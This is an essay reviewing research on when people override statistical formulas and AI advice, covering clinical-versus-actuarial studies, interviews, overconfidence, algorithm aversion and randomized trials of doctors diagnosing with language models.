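Grove and Meehl collected 136 studies that compared clinicians with formulas in predicting health or human behaviour, with outcomes ranging from psychiatric diagnoses to bankruptcies. They counted the two as about equal if the difference in accuracy was smaller than that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinician did better in 8. The full report on this collection, *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.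 Clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Recht cites a later review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), in which 52% of 48 comparisons favoured the formula, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician.

Training and experience made little difference to how clinicians fared against the formula. Extra information also helped less than one would expect. In most of the 136 studies, the clinician had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more than the clinician. In a 1943 study, for example, college counsellors predicted first-year grades after interviewing each student and reading an eight-page form, a personality inventory and several test scores. An equation that used only one aptitude score and the student's high-school record did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for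 men.

Grove and Meehl mention the clinicians' extra information mainly to show that the comparison, if anything, favoured the clinicians. This information is also relevant to the case for overrides, since these studies suggest that having private information is usually not enough to do better than the formula.

Experts occasionally outperform formulas. Dawes and colleagues describe a study in which a specialist who had examined intensive-care patients made better predictions than APACHE-II, a standard score of how ill a patient is. They reply that the score might have done as well if it had included whatever the specialist noticed, and that its successor, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors did. But hospitals can use only the scores that exist, and before APACHE-III, a doctor who had examined the patient had useful information that APACHE-II lacked.

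All these counts compare an expert working alone with a formula working alone. They don't measure what happens when the expert sees the formula's answer and changes it only sometimes. In a 1990 study of business forecasts that Dawes and colleagues discuss, Blattberg and Hoch recommended combining the two, with "50% model and 50% manager", because managers had information that the models lacked.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

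Goldberg also used the 861 profiles to build a formula from each psychologist's judgements. He used regression to find the weights on 11 test scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. The regression did not use the patients' real diagnoses, so each formula could only reflect the psychologist's habits. Yet 25 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, it still predicted better than its psychologist in 72% of comparisons.

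His explanation is that people apply their own policies inconsistently. They get tired, bored or distracted. The formula keeps the policy and drops the noise. The arithmetic runs as follows, with accuracy measured as the correlation with the true diagnosis:

accuracy of the formula = G × R

accuracy of the judge = G × R × S + pattern reading.

R is the accuracy of the best weighted sum of the scores. G is the correlation between the judge's formula and that best sum, so it measures how good her policy is. S is the correlation between her formula and her actual ratings, so it measures how closely she follows her policy. The last term is any accuracy she gains from patterns that no weighted sum can capture.

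For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and R was 0.46, so the formula's accuracy was their product, 0.31. Multiplying by S, which was 0.77, reduces this to 0.24 for the psychologist herself. Her pattern reading added a little under 0.05, bringing her accuracy to 0.28. Her departures from her own policy therefore contained some insight, but on balance they made her less accurate.

The improvement from 0.28 to 0.31 is small. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists helped more, raising accuracy to 0.35, because much of their noise cancelled out. This average also beat a formula built to copy it, which scored 0.33. So the psychologists' pattern reading added some accuracy once most of the noise was gone. But having 29 psychologists read every file is expensive, and Goldberg's simple sum of five scores was more accurate, at 0.44.

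Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, regard noise as the only plausible explanation for Goldberg's result, and cite a large review that found the same effect in many other tasks. But noise may not explain the whole gap between the judges and their formulas. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* re-analysed Meehl's data and found that models fit the clinicians' ratings better when they also included the scatter of a patient's scores. Some of the apparent inconsistency is therefore a consistent habit that a weighted sum does not capture. Ganzach (1998) took Goldberg's evidence of accurate pattern reading as a reason to look for more complex rules.

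Even crude formulas can predict better than experts. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes predicted how professors would later rate graduate students by giving equal weight to test scores, past grades and the selectivity of each student's college. His predictions correlated 0.48 with the professors' ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgement. Equal weights also predicted better than weights estimated from half the students, because a small sample gives unreliable estimates. Across their 136 studies, however, Grove and Meehl found that formulas with properly estimated weights did best.

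Dawes also tested whether a formula for rejecting applicants needed a way to make exceptions. He had found that a cut-off would have removed 55% of applicants to a graduate programme at the University of Oregon without rejecting anyone the committee accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly passed on any others who seemed to have special strengths. None of his colleagues noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. Each had a rival above the cut-off with a comparable strength. This shows only that the committee saw no need for exceptions, since nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. But it suggests why people make more exceptions when they consider files one at a time. An applicant's research experience seems like a reason to bend the rule when they can't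 see how many other applicants have it.

### How interviews can make predictions worse

People who override a formula have often met the person it assesses. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of Pennsylvania's parole system, where an interviewer met each prisoner and made a recommendation. The parole board followed the recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. The interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to what happened in the year after release, with a correlation of at most 0.06. A formula based on the type of offence, past convictions and breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is still poor. The comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers because the prisoners who impressed them least were the most likely to stay in prison, where nobody could test the prediction (the selective labels problem). But the board released 85% of the prisoners, so highly accurate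 ratings would probably still have produced a stronger correlation.

Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, tested whether people ignore a useless interview or let it worsen their predictions. They asked 76 students to predict other students' grades for a semester, gave them each person's previous average, and told them it was the best statistical predictor. The correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.31 when the students had interviewed the person for 20 minutes and 0.61 when the same students hadn't met the person. Repeating the previous average would have given 0.65.

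Dana and colleagues offer two explanations. One is dilution, in which irrelevant details draw attention away from useful facts. The other is that people can build a convincing story from almost any answers. In some interviews, the interviewee secretly switched halfway through to answering by a code based on the first letters of the last two words in each question. These interviews went on as normal, and the interviewers rated them just as informative as honest ones.

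They also describe a job candidate who arrived 25 minutes late and impressed the panel with her composure. She had the wrong time and thought she was early. The panel never asked a question that would have tested its impression.

The evidence that interviews are uninformative is stronger than the evidence that they do harm. The students in this experiment were not trained interviewers, and they had only seven semester averages to predict. In a second study, students watched an interview instead of conducting it, and seeing one made almost no difference to accuracy. Scientific American describes a test by Kausel and colleagues in which hiring managers chose between pairs of airline employees using scores on tests of intelligence and conscientiousness. The managers who also saw interview scores were more overconfident.

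Dana and colleagues concede that an interview might be worth having if it catches the occasional disastrous candidate, even if it leads to more ordinary mistakes, but they doubt that interviewers can tell disastrous candidates from false alarms. Structured interviews, in which interviewers ask everyone the same questions, predict job performance somewhat better than unstructured ones.

### What the comparisons leave out

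The researchers chose which outcomes to predict, and some of their choices favour a formula. Goldberg tested his formula against diagnoses that hospitals and clinics had already made, and Meehl's collection contained only patients they had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. The study therefore did not test the formula or the psychologists on doubtful patients, who most need a second opinion.

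Predicting an outcome is also only part of deciding what to do. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) objects that psychologists compared clinicians' risk assessments with those of formulas, but not the treatments that each would lead to. A doctor might estimate a risk badly but still choose the right treatment, because the same treatment is best across a wide range of risks. So these studies alone can't show that hospitals should make doctors follow guidelines.

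In many experiments the experts also worked in an artificial setting. Goldberg's psychologists saw only profiles of patients they never met. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), wonders whether the results carry over to natural conditions, and would like normal clinical judgement tested on a representative sample of real cases. The Pennsylvania parole study comes close to such a test. Its interviewers were doing their ordinary jobs with access to the prisoners and their files, but their predictions were still less accurate than those based on three facts from the record.

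Recht adds that Meehl's conclusion covers only questions with a short list of possible answers and machine-readable data. Meehl thought that clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. These limits now exclude fewer cases. In 1986 Meehl remarked that computers barely recognised printed characters, but language models can now process a patient's whole electronic record. Formulas may therefore be able to use facts that once gave clinicians an advantage over them.

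### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached expert judgement from opposite sides and expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, yet he felt just as confident about each new candidate. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often considered only one plan, imagined how it would play out and acted on it, usually successfully.

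In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if her environment is regular enough for the signs she can see to predict what will happen, and she has had a good chance to learn those signs through practice and feedback. How sure she feels is not a reliable guide to whether she is right.

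Nurses in intensive care for newborns seem to meet both conditions. They see many infants, and blood tests soon show whether an infant has an infection. Researchers found that experienced nurses could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first the nurses couldn't explain how. Some of the signs they used were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. By contrast, Goldberg describes a psychologist on a suicide-prevention line who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller, and so could work there for 20 years without finding out which of her impressions were right.

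People can develop skill under these conditions, but a skilled person may still do worse than a formula. Klein's field mostly identifies experts by their reputation among colleagues, and the research on fire commanders did not compare them with a statistical rule. The regularity that lets people develop skill also makes it easier to build a formula. Kahneman and Klein note that algorithms do better than people in highly predictable settings, where human attention lapses, and in very noisy ones, where people use weak clues inconsistently. The nurses' advantage was also partly temporary, because once researchers had learned from them which signs they used, they taught those signs to new nurses, and a hospital could add them to a formula.

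## Laboratory experiments on why people override

People who override a good formula usually lose accuracy, but the comparisons of experts with formulas don't show why people override them. The cause matters because someone who overrates her own judgement might need to see her own track record, while evidence of the algorithm's accuracy might be what helps someone who distrusts computers. To separate the causes, psychologists give people the same task and change one thing at a time, such as what they know about their own accuracy or whether they have seen the algorithm fail.

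### Overconfidence

In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) found that knowledgeable baseball fans lost accuracy by neglecting a simple decision rule. These fans, who had scored well on a quiz about the rules of baseball, were also more confident in their picks than people who knew less. Laziness is an unlikely explanation, since people used the decision rule even less when they had more reason to do well.

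But Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, point out that confidence was only correlated with ignoring the rule. Knowledgeable fans might have ignored it out of pride and felt confident for other reasons, in which case correcting their confidence would not make them follow the rule.

Sieck and Arkes therefore tried to reduce overconfidence and see whether people then used an aid more. Their participants played a new lawyer who had to predict whether each prospective juror thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. The jurors were real survey respondents, and participants saw five facts about each, such as age and how often the person went to religious services. Participants could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction. They knew it had been right for 77% of the people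 whose answers a statistician had used to build it. The equation was right for 74% of new people.

In the first experiment, students with access to the button clicked it in fewer than half of the cases. They were right 65% of the time, although their average confidence was about 76%. They would have done better by looking only at the juror's opinion of sex before marriage, which predicts the answer correctly 70% of the time.

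Sieck and Arkes then asked participants how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. One group estimated 61% and another, which had seen the correct answers during practice, estimated 49%. Both groups had been right in about a quarter of those cases.

Overrating their accuracy by 11 points is enough to produce most of that mistake, even though that mistake looks much bigger. Someone who thinks she and the equation are equally accurate must believe she is right in half of their disagreements. If she is in fact 9 points less accurate and they disagree on 20% of cases, the accuracy formula for overrides implies that she is right in only 27.5% of the disagreements. Her 9-point error about relative accuracy therefore becomes a 22.5-point error about how often her overrides are right.

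This overconfidence was hard to reduce. Telling students the correct answer after each of 120 practice cases did not lower their confidence on the test that followed. In a second experiment, with 148 paid participants, Sieck and Arkes showed some of them a graph comparing their confidence with their accuracy, including in the cases where they had disagreed with the equation, but this didn't work either. Other participants had to stop every 40 cases and say whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. They later looked at the equation more often but were just as overconfident. Sieck and Arkes suspect the exercise only got them used to looking at it.

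The third experiment was more successful. Half of the 75 students had to answer questions from memory about their average confidence, their accuracy, and how much they should adjust their confidence. In the next round, these students looked at the equation in 68% of cases, compared with 48% for the other students. Their answers matched the equation 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the others, and were right 68% of the time, compared with 64%.

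This is the most direct evidence that overconfidence leads people to neglect a good aid, but it is incomplete because average confidence was 74% in both groups. The feedback narrowed the difference between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy. Sieck and Arkes expected this, because people who look at the equation tend to adopt the confidence level it gives, which averaged about 75%. Their evidence that the feedback lowers confidence comes from a separate small test without the equation, where confidence was 71% with feedback and 75% without. The students who had received feedback consulted the equation more, but they still thought they had been right in 54% of their disagreements with it, when the true figure was about 20%.

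The students often hadn't looked at the equation's answer, so many of these departures weren't deliberate overrides. One participant did describe overriding deliberately, writing that when the equation's answer differed from their own, "I still went with my gut feeling".

### Seeing the algorithm make mistakes

People can also override an algorithm because they lose faith in it, even when they judge their own ability correctly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes in detail. Participants chose whether to rely on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's, either their own or another participant's. Some first saw how the algorithm, the person or both had performed, and a control group saw neither. After seeing the algorithm make mistakes, people chose it less often, although it was more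 accurate on average. They were more forgiving of a person's mistakes.

The error in this behaviour is that people hold an algorithm to a stricter standard than they hold a person. A mistake is a good reason to think a little less of an algorithm, but one that misses three cases in ten is still a better choice than a person who misses four.

Logg and colleagues point out that the control groups in the 2015 experiments either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent, although researchers have often cited those experiments as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. They also describe experiments by Dijkstra in which people favoured a computer's advice on logic problems even after seeing it err, so seeing errors doesn't always put people off. That reaction could still matter at work, because anyone who supervises an imperfect system for long enough will see it fail.

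### Trust in algorithms and trust in oneself

Logg and colleagues wanted to know whether people distrust algorithms or just prefer their own opinions. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound below the truth), and let them revise their guess. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. On average, people moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's figure and 30% of the way towards the other people's. The label had a similar effect when participants predicted the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

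In another experiment, participants had to rank an American state by its number of departing airline passengers, and they chose in advance whether an algorithm's estimate or a person's would determine their bonus. Of those offered another participant's estimate as the alternative, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those offered their own. The two groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, so distrust of algorithms can't explain the difference.

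Overconfidence might explain why some people kept their own estimates, since people rated their own as more accurate than another participant's. But on average they rated the algorithm's as more accurate still. Some of those who kept their own estimate may have wanted control or preferred to back themselves. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people followed their intuition while admitting that another answer was more likely to be right. A wish for control would also fit the finding in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. The airline experiment separates trust in oneself from distrust of algorithms, but not overconfidence from the wish for control.

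The experiment probably also understates how strongly people favour their own view at work. Participants chose before making an estimate or seeing any facts about the state, whereas an employee often chooses after forming an opinion about the case.

People can trust an algorithm more than another person and still show algorithm aversion by giving its advice too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants would have done best to abandon their own guesses almost entirely, but they moved only 34% of the way towards the algorithm's advice. They moved 24% of the way towards advice from one randomly chosen person, when about 50% would have been best.

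Logg and colleagues gave 70 experts who worked in American national security and 301 members of the public the same tasks, including forecasts about sales of electric cars, sanctions over a cyber attack, and Brexit. The public gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labelled as coming from people, while the experts heavily discounted both. When the advice appeared to come from an algorithm, the experts' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

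This resembles the result with the baseball fans, but the evidence about accuracy is limited because it comes from only three forecasts and the two groups differed in more than expertise (67 of the 70 experts were men, for example). On the cyber question, the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that then happened, so anyone who had started with a higher estimate lost no accuracy by ignoring it.

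### Using the same weight in every case

A person could give an algorithm the right weight on average and still override it badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) propose in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weight whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. They call this naive advice weighting.

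Suppose a model predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products, and the manager always gives her own estimate a weight of 0.3. She has no private information about the first product, but she guesses 130 and moves the forecast to 109. She knows that a television advertisement will raise sales of the second to 200, but she moves the forecast only to 130. She has adjusted the first forecast too much and the second far too little. Changing the weight would improve one forecast but worsen the other.

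Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment where people predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. People tended to use a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they encouraged people to stop averaging and adjust the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, which reduced error by 34%. Following this advice, the shop manager would start from the model's 100 and add only the effect of the advertisement.

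Reducing the weight people give their own judgment would address overconfidence, but these results suggest that people also need help working out what they know that the algorithm doesn't. How certain they feel is a poor substitute. When Sieck and Arkes's students worked without the equation, they were on average only three or four points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

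People may also fail to notice how much their information overlaps with the algorithm's. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who combines private information and an AI's recommendation imperfectly, for example because of correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping information as if it were independent. Take again a person with an error variance of 4 and a model with an error variance of 1, and suppose she gives her own estimate a weight of 0.2, which is best if their errors are independent. If the errors actually have a correlation of 0.5, the combined error variance is 1.12, which is worse than the model alone. She knows exactly how accurate she and the model are, so the error comes from counting shared evidence twice rather than from overrating herself.

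### Mistakes that nobody discovers

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how a supervisor can keep overruling a better machine because her decisions determine which outcomes she sees. In the paper's example, a doctor decides, with a machine's advice, whether each patient needs a biopsy. Because the stakes are high, she does what seems best for each patient and doesn't follow the machine just to test it.

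If she orders a biopsy against the machine's advice, the result shows which of them was right, but if she rejects its recommendation to do one, she may never find out. She can therefore learn how often the machine misses cancers that she suspects, but not how often it would have found cancers that she doesn't suspect. This is the selective labels problem as the decision-maker faces it. ESMT Berlin, where both researchers work, explains in its account of the research that someone can systematically override an algorithm without being averse to it.

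The model doesn't show how common this is among real supervisors. Missing feedback also can't be the only cause of bad overrides, since Sieck and Arkes's students stayed overconfident after seeing the correct answer to every practice case. But they had only 120 practice cases and didn't look at the equation on most of them. A doctor who saw the machine's advice and the true outcome for every patient might learn more.

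### Attention and effort

People can also do worse with a good algorithm because they check its recommendations less. Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter can accept the AI's recommendation without effort or work to check it. If checking is worth the effort only when the chance of error is above 10%, she will accept every recommendation that seems less likely than that to be wrong. A better AI produces more of these recommendations, so she checks fewer and misses the mistakes in the rest, which can make the final decisions worse.

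Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They decided whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview, and Dell'Acqua scored their decisions against the applicants' results on an international test. Some recruiters worked alone. The others used an AI and knew roughly how accurate it was. They practised with it on eight applications and received feedback before assessing the 32 that counted.

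| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that the better of the two imperfect AIs led recruiters to make less accurate decisions. But the one-point difference in correct answers could easily be due to chance. The evidence is slightly stronger on a ten-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence in each decision, where the difference is borderline statistically significant.

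The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the worse AI spent ten seconds longer on each application, while those with the better AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The difference may be better explained by the worse AI making recruiters more alert than usual than by the better AI making them less alert.

The comparison with the model alone is less favorable to overrides. Recruiters with the 85% AI would have gained about 11 points by following it every time. They followed about 74% of its recommendations, which implies that roughly 70% of their overrides were mistakes. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and almost every rejection was a mistake. They had read that the AI was right more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of its accuracy is an unlikely explanation. They may have doubted the claim, thought they could do better,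 or felt that they were being paid to contribute something, but the experiment can't show which.

Experienced recruiters gained less from the near-perfect AI than inexperienced ones did, and more from the 75% AI. Dell'Acqua takes this as evidence that experts add more when they depart from an imperfect AI's advice. That may be right, but the same habit reduced their gains when the AI was good. In Dell'Acqua's model, anyone who makes an effort always reaches the right answer, so distrusting the AI never does harm and the model can't represent this loss. But recruiters working alone were wrong 28% of the time, so a recruiter who checked an application carefully could still replace a right answer with a wrong one.

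### Whether overconfidence is irrational

In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst disputes how researchers usually establish that overconfidence is a failure of reasoning. He describes a quiz about which of two cities has more people, in which 200 people had an average confidence of 75% but got only 45% of the answers right. The usual conclusion is that they were more confident than their evidence justified. But someone can reason well from misleading evidence. A student whose teacher gives her an outdated geography textbook will be wrong about many cities without being irrational.

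Dorst accepts that poor calibration is evidence of irrational overconfidence, provided that the researcher has no reason to expect even well-founded answers to go wrong and that the answers are roughly independent, so one piece of bad luck can't spoil them all. In his hypothetical example, Calvin is 80% sure of each of 50 answers. An observer initially thinks the confidence Calvin's evidence justifies is equally likely to be any figure from 60% to 99%. If 70% of the answers turn out to be right, the observer's probability that Calvin is substantially overconfident rises from 37.5% to 78%.

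Suppose the observer also learns that the quiz was tricky, so that well-founded answers would be right ten percentage points less often than the evidence suggested. The same score then lowers the probability to 22%. Dorst argues that researchers nearly always have such information, because they know how many answers people got right overall. A score of 45% on the two-option city questions is worse than guessing, which suggests that those questions were misleading.

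The objection is weaker against Sieck and Arkes. They selected the jurors at random from a survey, so the cases weren't chosen to trick anyone. Some students had also seen the correct answers to 120 cases and knew roughly how accurate the equation was. They could have worked out from this that the equation would usually be right when they disagreed with it, but on average they still thought they were right about half the time. Dorst's argument is much stronger for the doctor who never learns about the cancers she missed, because she could be reasoning well from a record that leaves out many of her mistakes.

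Dorst agrees that calibration is a good guide to how wrong someone's past judgements were. A hospital deciding whether to restrict the doctor's overrides mostly needs to know how often those overrides are wrong, but the reason they are wrong affects what the hospital should try first. If she is overconfident because she never sees the outcomes, the hospital could follow up the patients she sent home and show her the results.

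## Medical trials of doctors working with AI

Most medical trials of AI compare doctors who have an AI with doctors who don't. A few also score the AI working alone, and that score is the benchmark for judging overrides.

### Trials that also score the AI alone

The best-known trial is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half could use only the usual sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 directly, its median score was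 92%.

The gap between 76% and 92% may not be due to overrides, because the doctors may never have seen the answers that scored 92%. The researchers had refined their prompt before the trial, while the doctors wrote their own, and more than a quarter of them had used a chatbot once or never. A doctor who asks GPT-4 a narrow question and gets a narrow answer hasn't overridden it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations for the gap. Goh and colleagues also report a significance test only for GPT-4 against the doctors without it. GPT-4 did significantly better, with an estimated lead of between 2 and 30 percentage points.

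Each case was worth 19 points, with 12 for listing findings for and against three possible diagnoses and only four for the final diagnosis and next steps. The scores are therefore not rates of correct diagnosis either. A language model produces such lists quickly and thoroughly, while a doctor with six cases to finish in an hour may leave findings out.

Some of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 that was meant to be easier to work with. It analysed the case and set out where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 70 doctors, using the same cases and scoring. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the others answered first and could revise their answers after seeing it.

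| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives a score of 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median. Both groups of doctors who used the AI did significantly better than doctors with the usual resources. The two groups did not differ significantly from each other, and the AI alone did not differ significantly from the doctors who used it. But the AI's score comes from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. These figures show no sign that the doctors improved on the AI.

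The 75% is the same doctors' score before they revised their answers, not the score of a separate control group, so part of their rise to 82% may come from having a second look at the case. After the revisions, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened even though the AI had been told to disregard the doctor's answers. An AI that repeats a doctor's ideas will tend to share her errors, so its agreement is not independent confirmation of her diagnosis.

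Doctors can also benefit from an ordinary chatbot on some tasks. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored over six percentage points higher than those without it.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

Some researchers have planted errors in an AI's advice to test whether doctors catch them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical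 adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, far more than chance would explain.

Only half the cases had faulty advice, so the loss in those cases was probably closer to 28 points. Still, the first-choice diagnosis of the doctors given faulty advice was right in 76% of all cases, compared with 90.5% for the doctors with sound advice. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the doctors were right in roughly 60% of the cases with faulty advice. So the trial gives evidence of automation bias, but it also suggests that doctors can correct many of an AI's mistakes. It had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

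*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by the same team, tested a way to help doctors spot the errors. In this trial, 72 doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again three of six contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher. This gain is useful, but the other models did part of the checking. If they can identify faulty advice, a hospital could also use them to correct it before a doctor sees it.

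#### An AI that gradually fails

Planted errors in a few cases resemble an AI's everyday mistakes, but a system can also break down altogether, for example after a software fault or a change in the equipment that supplies its data. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper describes the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten, and none of the last ten.

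Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer. This method, called cognitive forcing, is meant to help people notice when the AI is wrong by having them form their own view first, but it didn't work here. Overall accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when the people who answered first did worse (52%) than those who saw the AI's answer straight away (65%). Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because their unaided first answers had not become significantly less accurate; they were changing correct answers to agree with a faulty AI.

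Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell over the session, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% accuracy figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Deferring would have been reasonable at the start. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 96% of the time and their errors are independent, the AI will be right in about 86% of their disagreements. But most participants did not notice that the AI's accuracy later declined. Only six of the 48 mentioned a decline without prompting, and only 18 reported one when the researchers asked about changes.

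Doctors might spot a real failure more easily, because they would have other information about the patient, or less easily, because they would be busier and the decline might be slower. Medical experience made no difference in this trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an experiment in which wrong AI suggestions misled 27 mammogram readers at every level of experience.

#### Learning from outcomes

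*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would do better if they could see what happened to their patients, in two experiments with 223 doctors in total. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

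In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others, which meant many patients missed out on a treatment that would have helped them. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless. Doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 0.

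The doctors' choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, a typical doctor treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so she had only three untreated patients to compare their recoveries with. This is another case of the selective labels problem, although she could have avoided it by withholding the drug more often.

These results may also not be specific to AI. Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern in members of the public when the instructions did not attribute the labels to an AI. The doctors had no reason to think that the labels were experimental, and they knew nothing about a patient except the label, whereas a practising doctor would have more information. The experiments suggest that showing doctors outcomes may not be enough to improve their overrides if they rarely try the alternative.

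### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

Participants in the heart-sound trial sometimes trusted the AI too little and sometimes too much. In the first block, they were right 81% of the time with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they must have overridden correct answers more often than wrong ones. In the last block, all of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants accepted 42% of them.

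Both mistakes occur when a doctor's overrides have little to do with whether the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and she overrides it in 20 of the 100, more or less at random. On average, she will override 18 right answers and two wrong ones, and accept the other eight wrong ones. If she trusts the AI more and overrides it in only ten cases, she will on average reject nine right answers instead of 18, but accept nine wrong ones instead of eight. To reduce both mistakes, she has to get better at telling which answers are wrong.

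Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated why radiologists find this hard. They asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's history, which the AI did not use. They scored the answers against the combined opinions of five experienced chest radiologists. Although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history did, which is good evidence that radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks.

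The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain, so the average combines two opposite effects. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors by the radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

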